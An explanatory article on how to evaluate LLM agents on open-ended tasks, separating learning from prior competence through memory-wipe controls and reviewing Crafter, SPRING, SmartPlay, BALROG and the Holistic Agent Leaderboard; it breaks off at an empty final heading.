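# Evaluating LLM Agents on Open-Ended Task Suites: Measuring Learning as Well as Final Performance

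## Why a high score does not show that an agent learned

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing and code. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions, such as commands to run or moves in a game. It reads a description of its situation, picks an action, sees the result and picks again. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks report a single score for how well each agent did, which combines what the agent could already do when the test began with what it learned during the test. Researchers who want to measure only the learning have to design the test differently, and they disagree on how.

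### What a benchmark scores

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines the harness as the software around the model that controls what the model sees, carries out its actions and determines when an attempt ends. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same while the agent works. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness includes in its input. The agent remembers earlier steps if the harness shows the model a full record of them, but loses them if the harness deletes that record.

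So a benchmark score measures the model and harness together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "agent" to mean this combination. Changing the harness can change a score substantially. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another.

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks on which several agents compete. Some tasks have one right answer, and the agent passes or fails. An open-ended task, such as making a program run faster or earning as much as possible from a simulated shop, has many possible goals or solutions, or no known best result. Two agents can both manage the shop but one can do it better, and a single agent can keep improving for as long as the test lasts. A pass-or-fail task shows much less about learning, because the agent's score can't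 rise once it has passed.

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the environment's starting state to its end. A run is everything an agent does between two resets of its memory, and it may hold one episode or many. For example, when two people play a second game of chess, the pieces go back to their starting squares but the players still remember the first game, so the second game is a new episode in the same run. Terminology varies between papers. Anthropic calls a single attempt a "trial", while *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses "trial" for a series of episodes that starts with a blank memory.

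### Three places where learning can happen

Most of what an agent can do comes from training, which changes the weights and ends before the evaluation starts. Training and any instructions that developers have written into the harness give the agent its prior competence, meaning what it can do at the start of a run.

The agent can also learn within one episode. Suppose it is playing a text adventure, pulls a lever and finds that a door opens. Two rooms later it reaches another closed door, looks for a lever and pulls it. The agent has used its earlier discovery without any change to the model's weights, because the discovery is still in the model's context (the text that the harness currently shows it).

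The third case is learning across episodes. The adventure restarts with every door shut, but the agent walks straight to the first lever because it still has access to a record of the last game. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) formally defines this setup as one in which each episode begins from a fresh state, the rules of the environment stay the same, and the transcript of all earlier episodes remains in context. Other harnesses keep summaries, notes or files instead of the transcript.

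An agent's weights usually stay fixed during an evaluation, so whatever it learns has to sit in its context or in something the harness stores. The same model can therefore appear to learn faster in one harness than in another. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on a set of text games in two harnesses. From early episodes to late ones, its scores rose by 21.3 points in the first harness and 27.1 in the second, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for each game. Some researchers let the weights change during a test. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that retain experience in context, agents that update their weights and agents that do both, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning broadly enough to include all three.

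### Chollet's argument: skill can be bought

The case for measuring learning separately is older than LLM agents. The AI researcher François Chollet made it in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that a designer can make a system skilled at any chosen task, either by building in prior knowledge, such as much or all of a solution, or by training the system on the task until it does well. A designer with no limit on either can raise the score as high as they like. The score then reflects the knowledge and training they supplied more than the system's ability to cope with anything else.

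Chollet concluded that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Skill is what a learning process produces, and intelligence is a property of the process: how efficiently a system acquires new skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard the tasks were to generalise to. Generalisation difficulty means, roughly, how far the situations in the test differ from those the system has already met. The full definition averages over tasks and over possible courses of training, but the core of it, for a system that reaches a set level of skill, is a ratio:

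efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Two students who get the same exam mark have shown the same skill, but they may not have learned equally efficiently. One may have studied for ten hours, and the other for a thousand with a copy of last year's paper.

Not all critics accept Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this ability, but grants that the ability is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that the abstract grid puzzles Chollet published with the definition may measure little more than aptitude for that class of puzzle. That seems right as a warning about the limits of any single benchmark. But neither objection affects the narrower point that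 evaluators of agents need, which is that having a skill is different from being able to acquire one, and that a single score cannot distinguish the two.

### Two agents that finish level

In a hypothetical example, agents A and B each make five attempts at the same task and keep their memory between attempts. The third and fourth rows of the table show two possible results of a control run in which the evaluator wipes B's memory before every attempt.

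| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| B, memory wiped: first possible result | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B, memory wiped: second possible result | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

A and B have the same final score, and A has the higher mean, 60 against 40, but only B improves, by ten points an attempt. Averaging just the last few attempts does not show B's improvement either. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026), which studies agents over repeated episodes, aims to maximise the average over a chosen number of final episodes. A and B tie on this measure if it covers one final episode, and A leads by 60 to 50 if it covers three.

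Among real agents, too, the one with the highest score is not always the one that improves most. Li and colleagues tested eleven models in the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean score, 61.0, but Qwen 3.8 Max, with a mean of 51.1, improved most between early and late episodes, by 25.2 points compared with 23.0 for Opus 5.5.

A's flat line also doesn't show whether A learned. A may have learned nothing, or it may have learned everything it was going to learn in the first few minutes of its first attempt. A table with one number per attempt cannot show which happened. Wiping A's memory between attempts would not show it either, because if A learns that quickly, it would learn the same thing again each time.

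### Three other reasons for B's rise

B's scores alone do not show that B learned, because at least three other things could have produced them.

Agent B's scores may have risen because the later attempts were easier. "The same task" often means a new level, customer or set of numbers each time, and these vary in difficulty. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) treats a rising curve as a reliable sign of learning only when difficulty stays constant. The control is to have B repeat the same five attempts in the same order, with its memory wiped before each, and see whether the scores still rise.

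B may have been lucky. A model's behavior varies between attempts, so an agent that keeps trying will sometimes do well by chance. If B has a one-in-five chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, without learning anything. A steady climb like B's is less likely to happen by chance. Five different scores in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of being in ascending order, though about one such climb can be expected in a suite of a hundred tasks.

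Luck is far more misleading when a benchmark plots the best-so-far score, the highest score reached up to each point. Scores of 20, 30, 15, 60 and 25 look like noise, but their best-so-far curve is 20, 30, 30, 60, 60, which looks like progress. Such a curve can never go down, as *EdgeBench* (2026) notes about its own curves. An evaluator can control for this by giving B several fresh starts with the same total budget as one continuous run, then comparing the best fresh start with the continuous run.

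B may also have recalled something from training. Benchmark tasks, or close copies of them, can end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports evidence of it. Testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some of the foundation's older grid puzzles, written as arrays of whole numbers, without naming the puzzles or mentioning colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code those puzzles use. To control for recall, evaluators can test B on a version of the task with newly invented rules that its training cannot have included, and see whether it still improves.

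### What wiping the memory settles

Comparing B's scores with and without its memory shows how much of the rise came from learning. If B scores 20 every time with its memory wiped, the attempts were equally hard for it and the rise came from what it carried forward, which is learning. If the wiped B scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 again, the rise is not learning, since B had nothing to learn from. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) defines the benefit as the score with accumulated experience minus the score after a reset on the same task. The differences are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 in the first case, an average benefit of 20 points, and all zero in the second. If the wiped B went from 20 to 40, about half the rise would be learning.

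Li and colleagues report results close to the first case. With three different models, they compared a harness that discarded everything between episodes with one that kept the full history. The average change in score from early to late episodes was −1.6 points without memory and +11.4 with it. The individual changes without memory were −5.1, −0.1 and +0.3, so one model's score drifted by about five points even though it carried nothing over between episodes. Given drift of that size, the 2.2 points by which Qwen 3.8 Max improved more than Claude Opus 5.5 are weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

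The difference can also be negative, meaning the agent scores lower with its memory than after a reset. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment in which an agent answered the same 50 questions as its store of past dialogues grew. After 64 dialogues, the agent scored about 7 percentage points higher than it did after a reset, but after 256 it scored about 14 points lower.

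A memory wipe has to clear everything that could carry experience, including saved notes and files as well as the conversation. An agent with a long history also has more text in its context and may do more computation per step, so a careful control matches those too. Even then, the wipe does not fully rule out recall from training. Suppose B's first two attempts show it enough to recognise a famous game, and the strategy that earns 60 comes from guides it read in training. If its memory were wiped before each attempt, B would score 20 every time, because it would lose those clues. The improvement still counts as within-run learning because experience caused it, but B discovered which game it was playing rather than how to play it. Only the version with invented rules would show whether B could have worked that out.

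An evaluator may want to know what an agent can do now or how fast it improves at something new. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on measuring continual learning, treats these as separate quantities, because an agent that learns a great deal may still do worse than one that started stronger. The talk also adds cost as a third quantity. Someone who needs a job done once mostly needs to know what the agent can do now. A company that plans to leave an agent in its codebase for a year has more use for the rate of improvement, but it needs both measures to choose between A and B. If B kept gaining ten points per attempt, it would overtake A on the sixth attempt, but its total points would not match A's until the ninth.

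## Crafter and the game suites for language models: scoring a spectrum of abilities

Crafter is a small survival game that researchers use to test many of an agent's abilities at once. When it came out in 2021, the agents that played it started out knowing nothing, so a good score was evidence of learning. Language models now play it too, both on its own and as part of larger suites. They usually read the rules before their first move, so a good score is no longer evidence of learning in the same way.

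### The world and its 22 achievements

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presents Crafter, a two-dimensional video game similar to Minecraft but simpler. Every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees only the squares nearby. It loses health if it runs out of food, water or rest, or if a zombie or skeleton attacks it. At each step it takes one of 17 actions, such as moving west, placing a stone or making a sword. The episode ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

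Hafner scores agents on 22 achievements. A player can manage some straight away, such as collecting a sapling or drinking from a lake. Others require many earlier steps. To collect a diamond, for example, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which must be made from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. Mining the iron takes a stone pickaxe, mining stone takes a wooden pickaxe, and making the wooden pickaxe takes wood and a table.

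Hafner built the game for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's neural network by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for every health point regained or lost. It receives only images of the game and no instructions, so it has to learn that trees yield wood and that wood makes tables.

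Hafner limits each agent to one million steps so that the benchmark compares algorithms rather than computing resources. When he gave one agent, DreamerV2, 50 million steps, it learned to dig shelters, bridge lakes and block arrows with stones, and occasionally made iron tools.

An agent's success rate on an achievement is the percentage of episodes in which it unlocks that achievement at least once. Hafner counts every episode within the budget, including the early ones in which the untrained network does little better than random play. So if two agents end up equally skilled, the one that learned faster gets the higher rates. The same million steps serve as both training and test, and the agent's weights change throughout, unlike those of most LLM agents. Since the agent starts with almost no competence, its lead over random play is a fair measure of what it learned.

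### How the score is calculated

Hafner combines the 22 success rates into one number:

S = exp( (1/N) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate on achievement i, as a percentage from 0 to 100, and N is 22. To compute this geometric mean, we add 1 to each rate, multiply the results, take the Nth root and subtract 1. Without the added 1, a single rate of zero would make the score zero.

Suppose there are only two achievements. One agent always manages the first and never the second, so its rates are 100 and 0. The product is 101 × 1, its square root is about 10, and the score is about 9. Another agent manages each achievement half the time. The product is 51 × 51, and the score is 50. The plain average is 50 for both agents.

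The formula therefore favours agents that can do a bit of everything. Hafner's example is that going from never collecting a diamond to collecting one in 1% of episodes is a meaningful improvement, while going from 90% to 95% for wood is not. The first change adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the sum of logarithms, and the second adds only 0.05. Nobody has to decide in advance which achievements are hard, because the same increase in success rate adds more when the agent starts from a lower rate.

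Agents that specialize in a few achievements score lower, however good they are at them. So do agents that focus too narrowly on the game's reward. Every achievement earns the same reward, and Hafner notes that an agent with limited capacity may collect the most by perfecting the easy ones and ignoring the rest.

The table gives Hafner's scores and rewards, next to a plain average calculated from his success rates.

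| | Crafter score | Plain average of the 22 rates | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 63.2 | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 | 35.6 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6 | 21.1 | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3 | 23.5 | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore | 2.1 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| RND | 2.0 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Random play | 1.6 | 10.3 | 2.1 |

DreamerV2 learns an internal model of the game and uses it to plan. PPO and Rainbow are widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Plan2Explore and RND received no reward from the game and looked for situations they had not seen.

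Rainbow beats PPO on the plain average and on reward, but PPO has the higher score. Rainbow collects a sapling in 97% of episodes and PPO in 67%, but PPO makes a wooden pickaxe four times as often and sometimes goes on to mine stone. Their scores differ by 0.3 points, which is no bigger than the margin of error Hafner reports, so their order could easily change. The two agents without reward do worse than random play on the plain average but slightly better on the score, because they occasionally reach coal and stone, which random play never does.

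The gap between the human score of 50.5 and DreamerV2's 10.0 overstates how far DreamerV2 was behind by the end of its training. Hafner recorded 100 episodes by five experts, who had read the instructions and had several hours to practise. The experts unlocked all 22 achievements in each of five episodes, collected a diamond in 12% of episodes and ate a plant they had grown in 8%. The learning agents had no instructions, and their scores include all their early failures.

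### SPRING: a model that reads the paper first

Language models changed nearly every part of this arrangement. In 2023, most of them could not take images as input, so researchers wrote software that describes the screen in words, for example that there is a tree three steps to the north-west. This removed one of the difficulties Hafner had built in, learning to interpret images. The models also start with knowledge from their training, and they are too expensive to run for a million steps. Researchers leave the weights fixed, let the model play a few games and average the results, so the score no longer covers a long period of learning.

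Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), in *SPRING*, went further and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the source text of Hafner's paper. A language model first read the paper paragraph by paragraph, picked out what would help a player, and wrote notes listing the objectives, the actions and what each requires. During the game, GPT-4 received these notes along with descriptions of the last two screens. At every step it answered nine fixed questions, such as which objects were in view, whether its last action had worked and which three subtasks mattered most. Its answer to the ninth question was its next action.

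SPRING scored 27.3 with no training, while DreamerV3, the best reinforcement learning agent at the time, scored 14.5 after a million steps. Their rewards were much closer, at 12.3 for SPRING and 11.7 for DreamerV3, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in score is wider partly because DreamerV3's score includes its early episodes, before it had learned to play, and SPRING had no such phase. Hafner calculated rewards from only the last tenth of training. If DreamerV3's reward was calculated the same way, it was earning about as much as SPRING by the end of training.

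SPRING did best where the Crafter paper was most useful. It made stone tools and collected iron more than ten times as often as the learning agents. But it never placed a stone, which DreamerV2 had done in 29% of its episodes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the Crafter paper not mentioning any benefit from placing one. That single gap lowered SPRING's score considerably under Hafner's formula. If SPRING had placed a stone in every game and done everything else the same, it would have scored about 34.

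To see what the notes contributed, Wu and colleagues took parts of the system away.

| Version of SPRING | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full notes, nine questions per step | 12.3 |
| Notes without the rule that a wooden pickaxe needs a table | 9.4 |
| Only the list of actions and their requirements | 8.2 |
| No notes | 0.5 |
| Full notes, but only the final question | 2.4 |
| Full notes, with the weaker GPT-3.5 | 3.3 |

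Without the notes, SPRING scored lower than random play, which earns 2.1. The notes gave it, from the first step, the information that DreamerV3 had to discover by trial and error. Reading replaces learning in Crafter because most of what a beginner has to find out is a list of what requires what, which fits on a page. In terms of Chollet's ratio, SPRING has very little experience but a lot of prior knowledge. Its score shows that GPT-4 can turn written rules into sensible play, but gives almost no evidence of how well GPT-4 learns from playing.

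The version with the missing rule comes closest to a test of learning. SPRING tried to make a wooden pickaxe without a table, failed, tried other things and eventually worked out that it needed one. This learning within an episode probably did not last, since the model saw only the last two screens. Wu and colleagues wrote that LLM agents at the time could not improve through interaction.

*AgentKit* (2024), a follow-up, added explicit planning and a way for the agent to reflect on what had happened and learn from it. Its agent earned 80% more reward than a version of SPRING running on GPT-4-turbo. Because planning and reflection both changed, it is unclear how much of that gain came from learning.

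It's also unclear how new the game was to GPT-4. Wu and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had never encountered Crafter, because the game came out after its training data ended. But *Mars* (2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game correctly, perhaps because many of Crafter's rules are common sense or resemble Minecraft's. If GPT-4 knew that much, then SPRING failed without notes partly because it didn't use what GPT-4 knew.

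*Mars* addresses this by changing the rules of Crafter so that common sense gives the wrong answer and the agent has to learn from experience. In one type of altered world, giving the agent the ordinary Crafter rules made it do worse. ARC-AGI-3 avoids known games altogether.

### SmartPlay: labelling games by ability

Later in 2023, the lead author of SPRING included Crafter in *SmartPlay*, a suite of six games (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023). *SmartPlay* lists nine abilities that an agent needs, including planning, spatial reasoning, recovering from mistakes and learning from interactions, and grades how much of each ability every game requires. For learning from interactions, the grades run from 1, for a game that requires no learning, to 4, for a game with at least five separate things to find out.

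| Game | Learning grade | Past steps the model sees | Maximum steps | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slot machines | 2 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Rock Paper Scissors | 3 | 50 | 50 | 0.91 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.83 |
| Messenger, level 2 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 0.93 |
| Crafter | 4 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Minecraft (finding a landscape) | 1 | 2 | 200 | 0.61 |

The scores are for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on a scale where human players score 1:

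normalised score = (agent's score − lowest possible score) ÷ (human score − lowest possible score)

(The paper prints the numerator of this formula in reverse, but its results match the version above.) The human score comes from three players who knew the games well, some of whom co-wrote the paper. Each played Crafter only once.

Zero on this scale is the worst possible result, which can be well below chance. In the slot machine game, one of two machines pays better, and the agent has 50 pulls to find and use it. Its raw score is the number of times it picks the better machine. Picking at random gives about 25 and the human players averaged 45, so an agent that learns nothing scores about 0.56. Meta's llama-2-13b scored 0.50, which shows no sign of learning. GPT-4 did as well as the humans.

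That makes the slot machines a better test of learning than their modest grade of 2 indicates. The odds are hidden and the software shuffles which machine is better, so the agent can't know which to choose from training or the instructions. It can beat 25 on average only by learning from its own pulls, all of which it sees. An agent with no memory of its pulls would average 25, so comparing a score with 25 works much like the memory wipe in the previous section.

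Crafter has the top grade for learning, but it offers far worse conditions for learning. The agent gets SPRING's notes as a manual, which already contains most of the rules. Wu and colleagues justify the grade partly by what the manual leaves out, such as how much wood a table needs and how much stone a furnace needs. They saw GPT-4 try to build a table with one piece of wood, fail, and then succeed with two. But the model sees only the last five steps of a game that can last 10,000, so such a discovery can easily drop out of view before the model needs it again.

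To get a profile of abilities, Wu and colleagues average the game scores for each ability, weighted by grade:

ability score = Σ (grade × normalised score) ÷ Σ grade

From the table, GPT-4's score for learning from interactions is 8.14 ÷ 12, or 0.68. Games that require no learning still count towards this score because their grade is 1. These games, Tower of Hanoi, Messenger and Minecraft, make up a quarter of the total weight, and GPT-4 did fairly well at all of them. If the grades started at 0 instead, its score would be 0.60.

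A profile can still show differences that an average hides. GPT-4 matched the human players in one of the six games and managed about a quarter of their score in another, but its plain average of 0.76 suggests that it was somewhat worse than a person at everything. It is less clear whether the ability labels add anything to the six scores. Wu and colleagues found GPT-4 weaker at learning from interactions, handling mistakes and spatial reasoning. However, the nine ability scores are not separate findings, because they are all calculated from the same six games. Crafter counts towards every ability, with a grade of at least 2 in each, so one bad result there lowers all nine scores.

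### BALROG: one average over games of rising difficulty

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines Crafter with five other games, and the six range from trivial to extremely hard. In BabyAI, the agent follows instructions such as going to a blue ball. TextWorld is a set of text adventures, and Baba Is AI is a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. NetHack is a famously difficult dungeon game, and MiniHack consists of short tasks built from it.

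BALROG scores each of its six games from 0 to 100 and averages the scores. The table shows three models' results from 2024, which are now useful mainly as an illustration.

| Game | Time for people to master | What the score counts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | seconds | tasks completed | 68.0 | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| TextWorld | minutes | share of subtasks | 42.1 | 39.3 | 11.2 |
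| Crafter | hours | share of the 22 achievements | 32.7 | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| Baba Is AI | hours | puzzles completed | 37.5 | 33.7 | 43.9 |
| MiniHack | hours | tasks completed | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| NetHack | years | progress, judged by human games | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | | | 32.6 | 32.3 | 27.3 |

Llama 3.2 90B has the lowest average of the three but the best result in Baba Is AI. Almost all of its deficit comes from TextWorld, where it is about 30 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From the averages alone, it would look slightly weaker all round. The smaller differences in individual environments are less reliable, because each score is based on fewer games than the average is. For example, GPT-4o's lead of almost ten points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BabyAI could be chance.

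BALROG scores an agent in Crafter by the percentage of achievements it unlocks in an episode. This is the plain average that Hafner's formula was meant to replace, so BALROG's Crafter results aren't comparable with his or with SPRING's 27.3. Based on Hafner's success rates, human experts would get about 63% on this measure and random play about 10%, although BALROG's episodes are shorter than his.

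NetHack needed a new measure because the game's own points are a poor guide to progress. Players can win with a few hundred thousand points or several million. Paglieri and colleagues used a large collection of human games to calculate how often players who reached a given dungeon level, or a given experience level, went on to win. An agent's score is the higher of the two percentages for the levels it reached. A score of 7 in a game means that the agent reached a point from which about 7% of human players won, not that it finished 7% of the game. An agent could raise its score by running down the stairs as fast as possible, because it would get credit for the win rate of people who reached that depth by playing well.

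Leaving a game out of an average can change the result a great deal. When Paglieri and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro images as well as text, the images made almost no difference. Its average over the same five games was 25.2 without them and 25.8 with them. Its text-only average over all six games was lower, at 21.0, because it included a score of 0 in TextWorld, where Google's filter often flagged the game's harmless text as unsafe and returned no answer. TextWorld has no images, so the average with images leaves it out, and comparing 21.0 with 25.8 makes images seem much more helpful than they were.

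As a measure of learning, BALROG has much the same limits as SmartPlay. The instructions for Crafter list all 22 achievements and the requirements for each tool. By default, the model receives only the last 16 observations. Each episode starts in a new world, which makes solutions hard to memorise, but nothing the agent learns in one episode carries over to the next. Paglieri and colleagues describe their results as zero-shot, meaning the model gets no examples or practice beforehand, and they leave learning from experience for others to study with BALROG.

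### Current standings

The official leaderboard, which Paglieri and colleagues maintain, ranks models by their average progress across the games. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMem*, a Stanford paper by a different Wu, quoted its results for three of the six games in July 2026:

| Model | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 40.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | 55.0 | 27.5 | 2.6 |
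| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 1.4 |

In Crafter, the best of these models come close to the score of roughly 63 that Hafner's experts would get. In MiniHack, Gemini 3 Pro completed 16 of 40 games, whereas no model had scored above 15 with text alone in 2024. NetHack was still very hard for all of them, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead there comes from only five games and has a standard error of 3.2 points. The table omits newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so it probably understates what today's models can do. *System1-Arena* (October 2026) still uses Crafter, MiniHack and NetHack and scores them by BALROG's measures.

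The choice of average also determines how much NetHack matters. NetHack is the hardest game, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 6.8 is four times Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.7, but the increase adds less than one point to BALROG's six-game average. If BALROG used Hafner's formula, the same increase would raise the overall score more than an increase in the Crafter score from 28 to 57 would. I don't think either weighting is simply correct. Hafner's would reveal early progress on very hard games, but it would also magnify the effect of luck, because each model plays so few games of NetHack.

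### Does a task isolate an ability?

A profile of abilities is only useful if a low score in a game indicates a weakness in the ability the game is labeled as testing. Hafner considered sorting the 22 achievements into categories such as memory and exploration, but decided the choice would be too subjective. The two later suites support his concern. SmartPlay gives Crafter its highest grades for planning and for learning from interactions, while BALROG's similar table lists Crafter as requiring neither long-term planning nor working out how the environment behaves. The two suites give the agent much the same information about the rules, so the disagreement is mostly about the labels.

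Even single achievements are hard to interpret. Random play achieves "Wake up" in 94% of episodes and human experts in 73%, so the success rate does not measure skill at finding a safe place to sleep, although the achievement sounds like a test of that.

Some achievements also depend on others. None of Hafner's learning agents collected iron within a million steps, so they missed that achievement and the three that depend on it: the iron pickaxe, the iron sword and the diamond. Wu and colleagues removed the rule about the table, which 11 later achievements depend on, from SPRING's notes. An agent with a single gap in its knowledge can therefore look weak at half the game.

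An agent that never collects a diamond may not have learned that it needs an iron pickaxe. It may also fail to find iron, forget where the furnace was, or do everything right until a zombie kills it in the dark. Its success rate is zero in every case. The rates for earlier achievements narrow down the cause somewhat. DreamerV2 mined stone in 43% of its episodes but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%, so the main problem came after it had the stone. But these rates don't show whether it failed to discover the recipe, ran short of wood or wandered too far from its table.

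Finding the cause of a failure takes an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the game the same. Paglieri and colleagues tested knowledge this way by questioning the models about NetHack outside the game. GPT-4o answered correctly that eating rotten food is dangerous, but often died from eating it during play, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". The model had already learned the fact, so more practice at discovering facts would not have prevented these deaths.

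Wu and colleagues at Stanford did something similar for memory. They let Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, keep notes in files while it played. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read complete records of its games and repeatedly rewrote the harness (the code, the prompts and the layout of the files). In NetHack, for example, the agent's map file was filling up with thousands of duplicate entries, so Opus introduced a format that removed them. Qwen's weights did not change, but its progress rose from 25.0% to 47.3% in Crafter and from 7.5% to 27.5% in MiniHack.

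Much of the model's apparent weakness was therefore due to a poor harness. The Stanford team concludes that memory was the missing ability, but part of the gain may have come from knowledge of the games that a stronger model built into the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 had watched whole games before it rewrote the prompts, so it could have passed on some knowledge of how to play them as well as a better way of taking notes.

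The equivalent experiment for learning is to compare an agent's scores with and without its memory wiped, using a version of Crafter whose instructions omit some of the rules so that the agent has something to learn. The published SmartPlay and BALROG results include no such comparison. A low Crafter score therefore does not show that an agent is bad at learning, and a high score may only show that it can follow the instructions it was given.

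## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: comparing agents on shared tasks

SmartPlay and BALROG compare models on games. Someone choosing an agent for paid work also has to choose a harness and consider the cost. Developers' own results are hard to compare because they often test their models in different harnesses. In 2025, a team led from Princeton University launched the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many combinations of model and harness on the same tasks and records what each combination costs. HAL measures final performance without separating out learning, but the problems its team encountered with graders, costs and chance affect any comparison of agents, including one that measures learning.

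### Nine benchmarks under one set-up

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, selected nine existing benchmarks from four areas of work.

| Area | Benchmarks | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Using the web | Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench, GAIA | apply filters in an online shop |
| Scientific research | CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench, SciCode | reproduce the results of a published paper |
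| Software | SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO | fix a reported bug |
| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline | deal with a passenger's request |

HAL's software gives each task to the agent through a small standard interface, so a developer can plug in a new harness without rewriting the benchmark. It runs hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. It also saves every call to the model and counts the tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, which providers charge for. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. Before that, only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

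Most of HAL's nine benchmarks still have their own specialised harness, and Kapoor and colleagues tried a general-purpose one on only three. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a gap in HAL that two newer frameworks, Harbor and Exgentic, aim to fill. HAL is therefore better for comparing models within a benchmark than for following one agent across all nine.

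With the same models, the specialised harnesses beat the general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Their designers had written knowledge of the tasks into them, so some of that lead is prior competence that came from people rather than the model.

### Costs and reasoning effort

Agents with nearly equal scores can differ enormously in cost, as these pairs from the project's website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, show.

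| Benchmark | Model and harness | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 Medium in SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 |
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| SciCode | o4-mini Low, zero-shot harness | 9.2% | $1.74 |
| SciCode | o3 Medium, tool-calling harness | 9.2% | $111 |
| TAU-bench Airline | o4-mini High, tool-calling harness | 56.0% | $11 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general-purpose harness | 56.0% | $42 |

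On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so testing with only one of these harnesses would favour one company's models.

Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the agents that give the best accuracy for the money, called the Pareto frontier. The most expensive agent was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, which indicates good value rather than the highest accuracy. HAL also reports token use because prices change; the price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars.

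Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they reason for longer before acting. They ran four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, which gave 36 comparisons across benchmarks and harnesses. In 21 of them, the higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Even if all 21 had been reductions, chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in five if effort made no difference. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably help these 2025 models, but the result is poor evidence that it did harm.

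### What the logs revealed

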